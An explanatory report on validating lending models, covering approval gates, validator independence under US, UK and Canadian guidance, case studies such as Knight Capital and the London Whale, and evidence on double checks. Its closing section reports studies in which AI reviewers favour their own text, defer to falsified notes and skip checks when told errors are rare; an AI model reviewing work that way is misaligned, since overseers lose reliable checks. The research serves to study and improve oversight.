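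The 2011 guidance allowed a bank's control staff to grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation, with controls such as deadlines for finishing it and limits on the model's use. It also suggested recording any exceptions in the bank's model inventory, along with how long each model should remain valid.

The lender has to decide what happens when an approval expires. If the model stops, 800 applications a day go undecided. If the approver only gets a reminder, extending the date can become a habit. A workable compromise would be to warn people a month ahead and, once the approval expires, restrict the model to small loans until someone renews it.

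Some changes should end an approval early. The 2011 guidance called for validation before a bank implemented any redevelopment of a model or any material change in its structure or technique. New data sources and new groups of applicants are also sensible reasons to end an approval, even if the code stays the same.

Regular retraining is harder to handle because full validation each time may be impractical. If the lender retrains its model every month, it might allow a quick route for versions that change no more than 0.3% of decisions. Twelve such changes could together alter 3.6% of decisions, or 7,200 a year, without any version going through full validation. The lender can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last fully validated one.

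### Emergency release

Waiting for validation can also harm people. Suppose version 7 develops a fault that makes it wrongly refuse 40 more people a day, and the developer has a correction ready. If validation takes ten working days, another 400 people would be wrongly refused in that time.

The lender should first consider stopping the faulty part and having officers decide the affected applications by hand. Anyone on the monitoring team should be able to order this switch without passing a gate. If the faulty part cannot be stopped, an emergency release could require the automatic tests and one approver who did not write the correction. The release would expire after two weeks unless the validator had finished reviewing it.

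US guidance has become more permissive about using models before they are validated. The 2011 guidance allowed this, with compensating controls, when scarce data or other limitations made prior validation infeasible. The 2026 text, which the FDIC issued jointly with the other agencies, says validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use" but gives an urgent business need as a possible reason to use a model before validation. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform relevant stakeholders, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

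The newer text omits the suggested deadline for completing validation. It also allows urgent business need as a reason, which is harder for a validator to verify than scarce data because the claim of urgency usually comes from the managers who want the model released. The 2026 guidance is not enforceable, so the lender would be wise to write its own definition of an emergency and set its own deadline.

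### Knight Capital's unchecked release

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the cause to a faulty software release.

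Knight had written new code for the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The code reused a flag, or on-off switch, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

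Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market. Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

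Installing the code gradually gave Knight little protection, because the trading programme that used it did not open until 1 August. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, but the SEC considered them a chance to find and fix the problem in time.

Knight's attempt to undo the release made things worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, and the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is itself a release, so the lender should test that process before it needs to use it.

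The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, but the conclusion is plausible because a second technician only had to notice that one server differed from the other seven. Software comparing hashes would have found the same difference. Someone who reviewed only the new code might well have missed the problem, since that code worked where Knight had installed it. The case is good evidence for checking what is on the servers, but much weaker evidence that validators find subtle faults in models.

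Knight's chief executive had also signed an annual certification of the firm's trading controls in March 2012, but this did not help. The certification stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive did not notice the difference.

### Evidence on gates in practice

Researchers have proposed many ways to build a gate but have published much less evidence about how well gates work. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, which they selected by screening 2,590 database records and searching further. The approaches in these studies include the fail-closed design, a gate that demands stricter checks and human approval for higher-risk models, and a system that can quarantine or withdraw a model that breaks its rules. Many of the studies propose architectures or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic production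 settings or over long periods. The review also found relatively little research on human oversight, including how to assign responsibility and fit people's decisions into live workflows.

Even when researchers run experiments, they may not test the gate. In two experiments, Sulpovar and colleagues measured whether their system gave AI agents current documents and whether it returned the same documents for repeated queries. Neither tested whether stopping authors from approving their own work prevents errors.

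Adoption seems limited too. One study in the review examined 53,925 open-source code repositories and found that developers used simple experiment-tracking tools far more than tools for managing workflows, validating models after deployment or detecting changes in data. Another found that developers rarely logged fairness measures in 85 machine-learning projects that already used fairness, privacy or explanation libraries. Banks have supervisors and more to lose than open-source projects do, so these figures probably understate the use of gates in lending.

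The selection of studies is also somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers screened the papers, and their agreement was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full texts, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They settled disagreements by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set.

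## What it means for a validator to be independent of the developer

A validator is independent to the extent that they are free from the developer's stake, influence and assumptions. A validator with no stake in a model can still share all of the developer's assumptions about it. The lender's release rule rejects any validation report written by someone in the version's change history. A colleague who sits next to the developer satisfies this rule, even if both of them earn a bonus when version 8 launches and both believe that the income field holds monthly figures.

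### Degrees of separation

The lender could choose among several validators for version 8:

| Validator | What this removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer on the same team | The author's attachment to the work, and slips the author reads past | The same deadline, manager, bonus and habits |
| Another team under the head of lending | A direct share in the project | A manager who wants the launch and sets both teams' pay |
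| A team under the chief risk officer | The head of lending's power over the validator's career | The firm's wish to launch, and often the same data and training |
| Another firm | Career dependence on the lender's managers | The fee, and the hope of more work |
| Any of these, using separate data and methods | Assumptions built into the developer's data and code | Assumptions common to the whole profession |

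Testing a model on separate data can matter more than having a validator from outside the developer's team. Suppose the developer has prepared a file of past applications with some yearly incomes in the monthly column. An outside firm that tests the model only on that file may find nothing wrong, because the model was trained on data with the same mistake. A teammate of the developer who rebuilds 200 of the records from the original application forms will probably notice the mistake within a day.

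Outside firms have interests too. If the head of lending picks the firm and pays its fee, the firm may lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. The lender can weaken that pressure by having the board's risk committee hire the firm. The lender also needs someone on its own staff who can follow the work. In its edition of the 2011 guidance, the FDIC told banks to agree on a written scope with outside validators and to name an internal person able to understand and evaluate their results.

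### How a safety standard grades independence

Safety engineers have a formal scale for this. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure climbs too high. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how reliable it must be. If a plant rarely needs the function, SIL 1 means that it fails on fewer than one in ten of the occasions when the plant does need it, and SIL 4 means fewer than one in 10,000. The level then determines the minimum independence of whoever assesses the system's safety:

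| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person outside the work under assessment |
| SIL 2 | Such a person, or a separate department if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

A "separate organisation" can be part of the same company, as long as it has its own management and resources. A bank's risk division might therefore qualify, but it is doubtful that a consultancy reporting to the head of lending would.

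The lender could copy this scale by having a colleague of the developer validate the help-line forecast and a team under the chief risk officer validate the loan model. But the scale covers only people and management, so an assessor from a separate organisation could still rely on the manufacturer's test data.

### Effective challenge

The 2011 guidance treats independence as one ingredient of effective challenge, which has three conditions: incentives, competence and influence.

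A validator has good *incentives* if finding a serious fault does them no harm. A bonus that depends on the launch date gives them a reason to overlook faults that could delay it. The FDIC expects incentives to be stronger when validators are more separate from development and when pay and company culture support criticism. It suggests tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their validations.

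*Competence* covers both modelling skill and knowledge of the business. A good statistician who has never read a loan file may not realise that a fruit picker's September payslip is a poor guide to income for the rest of the year. The Central Bank of the UAE treats competence as part of independence. It requires validators to have an advanced understanding of modelling methods, and the expertise and freedom to defend views that differ from those of the developers and management. Banks must not base decisions on reports from validators who lack these qualities. This seems right, because a validator who cannot follow the mathematics has to trust the developer's account of it.

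*Influence* comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The FDIC suggests looking for a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. If the lender's validators asked for changes in their last ten reports and the developers made none, the validators' place on the organisation chart is little evidence of influence.

### What changed between 2011 and 2026

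Under the 2011 text, the people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in whether it passes. The FDIC and its fellow agencies left that sentence out of their 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, and now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

The change is smaller than it looks. The 2011 text already said that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. It let developers and users do some validation if an independent party critically reviewed their work and did further checks. The agencies still want effective challenge to come from experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and still list misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict of interest.

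But the agencies have dropped the general preference for validators without a stake and the explicit requirement that an independent party check validation work done by developers. A bank could now merge its development and validation teams and argue that its reviews are as rigorous as before. The guidance is also not enforceable.

The agencies are right that a separate department can do poor work, but rigour is hard to judge from outside. "No material faults found" may describe a sound model or a validator who barely looked, and an approver who does not repeat the tests cannot easily tell which. It is much easier to find out who sets the validator's pay. Checking the structure is therefore a useful way to spot possible problems, but it gives only weak assurance that the validation was rigorous. A bank that wants to rely on rigour should measure it, for example by planting known faults in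 a copy of a model and counting how many its validators find.

### The British and Canadian positions

British supervisors are firmer about structure. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023 and in effect since May 2024, says that validators should take no part in developing a model and have no stake in its approval. The background section offers banks a choice of methods, such as separating reporting lines and incentives or having an independent party review the test results.

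A later principle largely removes that choice. Under it, firms with permission to calculate their regulatory capital using their own models should have separate reporting lines for developers and validators, and SS1/23 applies only to firms with that permission. The separation extends to model owners, the people accountable for a model's development and use. If the head of lending owns the loan model, the validators should not report to the head of lending, even if the developers work in another division. Validators should also be able to take concerns to the board or its committees.

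The Canadian guideline, E-23, is less specific. OSFI lets institutions use internal reviewers or objective third parties for the independent review and does not prescribe a reporting line. It also lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if either compensating measures are in place or the "model stakeholder group" justifies the use. OSFI's definition of a stakeholder includes the model's developer, owner and users, so the people who most want the model could help justify overriding the reviewer's findings. An approver would be wise to ask the reviewer for a written reply to that justification before accepting it.

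### The argument for separation

The American, British and Canadian documents contain no measurements of how much separation helps. The case for it rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Developers miss faults in their own work that someone else could find.
2. People with no stake in a model's approval see and report more of its faults.
3. People outside the project know enough to judge it.
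4. Their findings change the model, or the decision to release it.

Each of these can fail on its own.

Developers know which parts of the model they hurried and which data they distrusted. This helps them find faults they suspect, but it does not help them catch their own false beliefs. A developer who wrongly thinks an income field is monthly will also write test cases with monthly incomes, and the model will pass them. A second person may not share that belief, but they will inherit it if they learn what the field means from the developer's documentation. This is why separate data belongs among the degrees of independence.

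Having no stake in a model does not obviously make people better critics of it. Someone who gains nothing from its success might not care, while the staff who use it have good reason to want it to work. The FDIC values users' criticism for this reason but describes it as patchy. Users concentrate on what affects their own results and are less likely to challenge an error that benefits them. Suppose version 8 wrongly refuses 2,000 applicants and wrongly accepts another 2,000. A sales team paid by the number of loans will soon complain about the refusals but has little reason to mention the acceptances.

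Validators need a stake in the quality of the review, but this is difficult to arrange. If the lender paid them for each fault, it would get long lists of trivial ones, and if it paid them for faults that later caused losses, they might wait years for the money. Outside scrutiny helps a little. UK supervisors expect internal auditors to verify that validators have the right incentives, experience and standing. Under the FDIC's text, auditors who carry out validation work themselves should not then assess the bank's whole system of model controls.

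The most serious objection in practice is that the validator knows less about the model than the developer does. The developer may have spent six months on version 8, and the validator has a few weeks. The developer knows why the team left out loans from the pandemic, which supplier's data arrives late and which approaches failed. The validator learns most of this from the developer, who can steer the review without being dishonest, simply by leaving out what seems unimportant.

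Better documentation makes up for some of the lost knowledge. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants it to be detailed enough for an independent expert to reproduce the model's estimates and results. This is a demanding test, because a missing step produces a different number. The validator should also get the raw data and a record of the approaches the developer abandoned. None of this fully replaces six months of experience, so the lender should expect validators to be better at questioning assumptions than at finding obscure faults in the code.

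In small firms, the objection is mostly about cost. A lender with two data scientists cannot set up a validation department. The two could validate each other's models, which preserves expertise but encourages leniency, since each knows the other will soon review their work. Hiring an outsider avoids this, but the firm must also pay for the time the outsider spends learning its data and systems, a cost that the FDIC told banks to weigh against the benefits. A sensible compromise is to have the colleague run the routine tests and an outsider spend a few days on the assumptions behind the one or two most important models. A small lender's errors affect fewer people, but they harm each wrongly refused applicant just as much.

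A validator's report, however good, has no effect if the organisation ignores it and launches the model anyway. The 2011 text therefore gave validators explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and gave control staff the power to restrict a model's use. Under SS1/23, whoever approves a model should ensure that people act on the validator's recommendations for fixing it.

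A validator can also lose independence over time by influencing the model's design. Suppose the validator of version 7 finds that the model treats irregular incomes badly and proposes a better formula, which the developer adopts in version 8. The validator is now partly the author of version 8 and is likely to judge the formula favorably. It is better to have another validator review that part of version 8 than for validators to stop suggesting remedies, which would waste their expertise. The release rule would not catch this case by itself, because the validator never edited the code and so does not appear in the change history.

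If validation takes four weeks, the lender could instead have given the developer four more weeks to test. So even if all four premises of the argument hold, separation is worthwhile only if the validator finds more faults, or more serious ones, than the developer would have found in that time.

### JPMorgan's London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's separate review group approved a badly flawed risk model in January 2012. The model measured the risk of credit derivatives that the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) traded in London. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the "London Whale". The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on them that year.

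The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. In January, the CIO's VaR was above its limit. The new model then cut it roughly in half, ending the breach without the traders having to reduce their positions, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In May, the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

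According to the bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), the modeller worked for the CIO and had never built a VaR model before. Staff ran the calculation by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or about 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or about 9.5%. Halving the measured movements made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

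The bank's Model Review Group had not built the model and did not trade the portfolio, and it had enough expertise to notice the spreadsheets. According to the magazine CFO, the reviewers found the process "error prone", but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation. The group had included automation in an action plan but approved the model before anyone had carried out the plan, and the task force found that nobody followed up.

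Influence is the condition that failed most clearly, because the reviewers identified a serious weakness and nothing changed. But they may not have lacked power, since they could apparently have withheld approval until the calculation was automated, and chose not to. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO led the reviewers to hurry, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook operational problems. If so, incentives failed as well, even though the reviewers worked outside the trading office.

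Their work was also less rigorous than their expertise allowed. The group required only limited back-testing and did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because it assumed that the more sophisticated model would be more accurate. Running both models for a few weeks would have shown that the new one cut the VaR by half, and someone would have had to explain the drop. The case supports the American agencies' point in 2026 that a separate department does not guarantee a rigorous review.

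The task force could not establish when the faulty formula entered the spreadsheet, so the reviewers may never have had a chance to see it. If it was added after approval, the remedy was to automate the calculation and control changes to it, as the reviewers had asked. At the lender, the approver could have let such a model run for 30 days and had the gate withdraw it after that if the automation was unfinished.

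Structure did matter elsewhere in the bank. CFO reported that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the CIO's practices, and that the office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss either. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisories in the first four months of 2012, so managers might also have disregarded a breach revealed by a correct VaR.

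### Models bought from a supplier

Suppose the lender buys its next loan model from a supplier. Its validators did not help build the model and do not work for the supplier, so they are highly independent of the developer. But the supplier treats the code and training data as trade secrets, so the validators are much less able to judge the model. They may also have a new conflict of interest if their managers chose the supplier and have already signed a three-year contract.

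Regulators expect financial institutions to validate a supplier's model even when the supplier keeps its details secret. Under the FDIC's 2011 text, banks were to obtain evidence from the supplier about the model's design, testing and limitations, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models when they could not see the code. In 2026 the FDIC and its fellow agencies kept the main idea that banks should validate the supplier's product, internally or through outsiders, and monitor its results. UK banks should satisfy themselves that a supplier's model has been validated to their own internal standards, and should validate their own use of it. When Canadian institutions asked for more specific guidance on "black-box" models, OSFI replied that validation and monitoring should be in proportion to the model's risk.

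The lender can do much of this without seeing the code. It can back-test the purchased model on 10,000 of its own past loans. It can raise an applicant's monthly income from $3,000 to $3,010 and check that the score barely moves. It can also run version 7 on the same applications and have officers study the cases where the two models disagree.

If the supplier trained its model on pooled records that include the lender's own loans, the model's results on those loans will look better than they should. The lender can avoid this by testing only on loans whose outcomes became known after the supplier finished training, but it has to know when training ended and wait for enough loans to mature.

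Tests from outside also tend to miss rare faults. If a certain combination of answers made the model refuse a good applicant, and one application in 10,000 contained it, a random test of 5,000 applications would have only about a 39% chance of including such a case. In a year of 200,000 applications, the model would wrongly refuse about 20 people. Someone reading the code might spot the faulty line in an afternoon.

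An outside assessor who examines the code under a confidentiality agreement could close part of this gap, and several buyers could share the cost. If the supplier hires the assessor, it can choose the firm and the questions, and the report may cover a typical bank whose customers are quite unlike the lender's. The buyers could insist on choosing the assessor together, though a small lender has little bargaining power alone. Buyers of general-purpose AI models have the same problem and depend heavily on the reviewers inside the laboratory that built the model.

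The lender can still refuse to buy the model, or use it only for small loans until the lender has enough results of its own. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so its validators should list the evidence they require while suppliers are still competing for the sale.

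## How many more errors a second checker finds

A loan officer who misses 30% of a lender's 2,000 wrong refusals leaves 600 uncorrected. A second officer who reads the same files and also misses 30% of the 2,000 will reduce the 600 to 180 only if they are as good at catching the errors the first officer missed as they are at catching errors in general.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Let m₁ and m₂ be the probabilities that each checker misses an error. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability m₁ × m₂. Otherwise the result also depends on r, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two always miss the same errors:

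P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1−m₁) × m₂(1−m₂))

The formula comes from the definition of correlation. Each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both are 1, minus m₁m₂, and the standard deviation of each score is √(m(1−m)), where m is that checker's miss rate. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives the formula.

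For two officers who each miss 30% of the errors, the square root is 0.21. At r = 0, 9% of the errors, or 180 refusals, get past both officers. At r = 0.5, the share rises to 9% + 10.5% = 19.5%, or 390 refusals. At r = 1, it is 30%, or 600 refusals, and the second officer finds no errors that the first missed.

The correlation can also be negative. If one officer concentrates on income and the other on debts, each may catch much of what the other misses, so fewer than 180 errors get through.

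Officers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose half the wrong refusals are obvious and half are subtle, and each officer misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Each officer still misses 30% overall. But both miss 1% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones, which averages 13%, or 260 refusals. The correlation between their misses is about 0.19, and physically separating the officers would not lower it. Giving the second officer different evidence, such as a letter from the applicant's employer, might lower it.

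### When each checker relies on the other

So far, each officer has worked as carefully as they would alone. But an officer who knows that a colleague will read the same file may skim it. The table shows how many of the 2,000 wrong refusals both officers miss as they become less careful. One careful officer working alone misses 600.

| Each officer misses | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 390 |
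| 40% | 320 | 560 |
| 50% | 500 | 750 |

At r = 0.5, two relaxed officers who each miss about 42% of errors catch no more between them than one careful officer working alone. If each misses more than that, the lender would catch more errors with the one careful officer.

Checking less can be rational when a draft is unlikely to contain an error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a person should spend checking a draft if finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600. The best checking time is 5 × ln(q / 0.85%) minutes, where q is the chance that the draft contains an error and 0.85% is 5 / (600 − 10). This is about 12 minutes when q is 10% and less than one minute when q is 1%. Below 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time.

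For the lender, this means a second officer should check less if the first has already removed most of the errors. The danger is that the second officer overestimates the first. If they believe that 1% of the files still contain an error when 10% do, they will spend under a minute on each file, which will look efficient on their timesheet, but they will let errors through in about 8.5% of files. With the right belief, they would have let errors through in 0.85%.

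### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of whether this works and rated three as good. In one, covering 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. Another found no significant effect, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule.

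The study that found no significant effect was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Among pairs giving insulin, which required a double check, 33% noticed a planted dose error, compared with 9% of those giving a sedative, which needed only one check. The detection rate was higher with double-checking, but the sample was small, and the nurses may have been warier of insulin.

A trial with 5,238 insulin injections shows how easily such research can be biased. Koyama and colleagues point out that the double-checking group reported its own errors anonymously, while researchers found the other group's errors in patients' records. People report only some of their errors, so the method favoured double-checking. Despite this bias, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many of the injections.

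Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished an independent check from a "primed" one, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect. A later study at a children's hospital in Sydney recorded this difference while observing 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and set out the procedure step by step. The nurses double-checked more than 93% of these, but only 36 of the checks, about 1%, were independent. In the rest, one nurse had given the other information, such as the name of the drug.

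The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 and the others had 71, counting every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Only 231 doses went without a full double check, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. It makes a large benefit from primed checks unlikely, but provides almost no evidence about independent ones. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

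When the double check was optional, nurses who chose to have one made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for those who didn't. Less experienced nurses asked for checks more often. One explanation for the lower error rate is that a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt and tells the colleague where to look, but the doses nurses chose to have checked may also have differed in other ways.

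Two nurses can do much better under good conditions. In a simulation at a British children's hospital, nurses working alone caught 49 of 76 planted problems (64%), and pairs caught 37 of 42 (88%). If each nurse independently misses 36%, the formula predicts 87% for a pair. With so few problems, the close match may be luck. Nurses in a simulation also don't have a full ward of other patients waiting. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles in practice.

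The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, objected to Koyama and colleagues' conclusions. Its advice to use independent checks selectively is sensible, since a hospital that requires them for nearly every dose will mostly get primed checks instead. But the advice rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

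### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening gives better figures because programmes later learn about many of the cancers that both readers missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists. The second radiologist could not see the first's opinion.

By the next screening round, 866 cancers had been found. The first readers had missed 250 of them (29%). The second readers caught 82 of those 250, so both missed 168 (19% of the 866). Assuming the second readers were as good as the first, both would have missed about 8% if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses (r) was instead about 0.54, even though neither could see the other's opinion.

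Some of that correlation comes from tumours that were invisible on the day of the scan, not from the readers' judgment. Such a tumour counts as a miss for both readers, and a third radiologist would not have found it either. The first readers also knew that somebody would read after them. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that the first readers may have read differently without this safety net, in which case the figures for a single reader may be too pessimistic.

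The second readers called back another 612 women, of whom 530 did not have cancer. That is between six and seven false alarms for each additional cancer found. Some of the small tumours they found might never have caused harm.

In England, some breast screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's opinion and others hide it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices using records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no reason for recall, visibility made no difference. Second readers were apparently swayed more by opinions in favour of recall than by opinions against it.

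Hiding the first opinion did not clearly change the number of cancers found. A third reader or a group settled disagreements at these centres, which may have limited the harm from seeing the first opinion. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison without arbitration, in which hiding the opinion raised the share of cancers found from 76% to 83%. The English centres may also have differed in ways other than blinding, since first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier opinion to see.

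### Replacing one reader with AI

A computer program and a radiologist might miss different cancers, which would make the program a useful partner even if it were no more accurate. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective trial in which a radiologist and an AI system together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 9% more.

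*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) also replaced the second radiologist with an AI system, using past scans of 45,602 British women. Pairs of readers settled the disagreements. Before this arbitration, a radiologist and the AI system between them had flagged 34% of the cancers found at the next screening, compared with 13% for two radiologists. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8% with the AI system and 5.5% with two radiologists, because the arbitrators rejected most of these early warnings. They overruled the AI system on 93 women who did have cancer.

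The arbitrators had some excuse, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could compare locations, the AI system had the right answer but had marked the wrong place. Arbitration also removed many false alarms, and accuracy was no worse than with two radiologists. The number of human readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 53%. A second checker who disagrees more often creates more work for the arbitrator, and finds more errors only if the arbitrator recognises when that checker is right.

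The largest completed trial, MASAI in Sweden, tested a different arrangement, in which an AI system sorted the scans, sending some to one radiologist and others to two (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group with two readers (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). The trial supports reserving the second reader for riskier scans, but it does not isolate the effect of replacing one reader with AI.

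A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing that replacement, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). In an earlier British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's system at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to readjust the system's threshold for raising an alarm. This is a reason for caution, because a badly set threshold affects every scan until somebody notices, not just the scans one tired radiologist reads in an afternoon.

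### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead, after three people had approved the payment, it sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan explained how this happened in a 2021 ruling.

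Citibank's software required staff to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then divert the principal to an internal account by changing three settings. A contractor's employee in India changed only one. A colleague there checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that the one setting was enough, which contradicted the software's manual.

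If three people each miss one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. That calculation doesn't apply to an error that all three regard as correct procedure. A fourth approver with the same training would not have helped. A clerk who compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due would have stopped the payment, even without knowing anything about the settings.

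The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not state the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Judge Furman let them keep it, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022.

### AI models as validators

An AI model can read all of version 8's code and documentation in an hour and rerun the developer's tests overnight. As a validator, it would have no career or bonus at stake. But if an AI model also helped write version 8, the two models may share a misunderstanding, as Citibank's three approvers did.

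*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to score their own text above other text that people judged equally good. Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact figures may have changed. A lender that uses AI for both development and validation should still choose different models, but it should not assume that their errors will then be unrelated.

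AI reviewers can also defer to what they read. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had only AI models look for security flaws in code accompanied by notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. False notes that a safety check was present cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. If the same holds for credit models, a developer's false note that "all incomes are monthly" could mislead an AI validator more than an unfounded warning would.

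Telling the models to be sceptical did not work reliably. When one model verified each note in a separate step before judging the code, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model improved less, and its gain could have been due to chance.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), a small pilot, also used AI models as reviewers. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images and then received a false finding. The most advanced of the four abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was a quotation from a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The quotation also reached the model in a different way from the tool's output, so deference to human experts may not explain the difference. More worrying for an approver, the models' written reasons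 almost never mentioned the conflict and often cited the image as support for the new, wrong answer.

Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer checks less when it trusts the author. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the true values. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes lost and an error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When the reviewer knew this rate, it checked all the briefs and no error got through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the 40.

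The AI reviewer was able to find the errors. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Skipping a full check was reasonable at a 3% error rate, because the check would not have been worthwhile. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% rate as unverified did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

This failure is easier to fix in software than in people. The lender can require the AI validator to carry out every check on a list, confirm from logs that it did so, and withhold the developer's record and conclusions until it has finished. In another part of Lijo's experiment, a reviewer told nothing about the author checked every line of all 20 drafts. (It found no errors, because there were none to find.)

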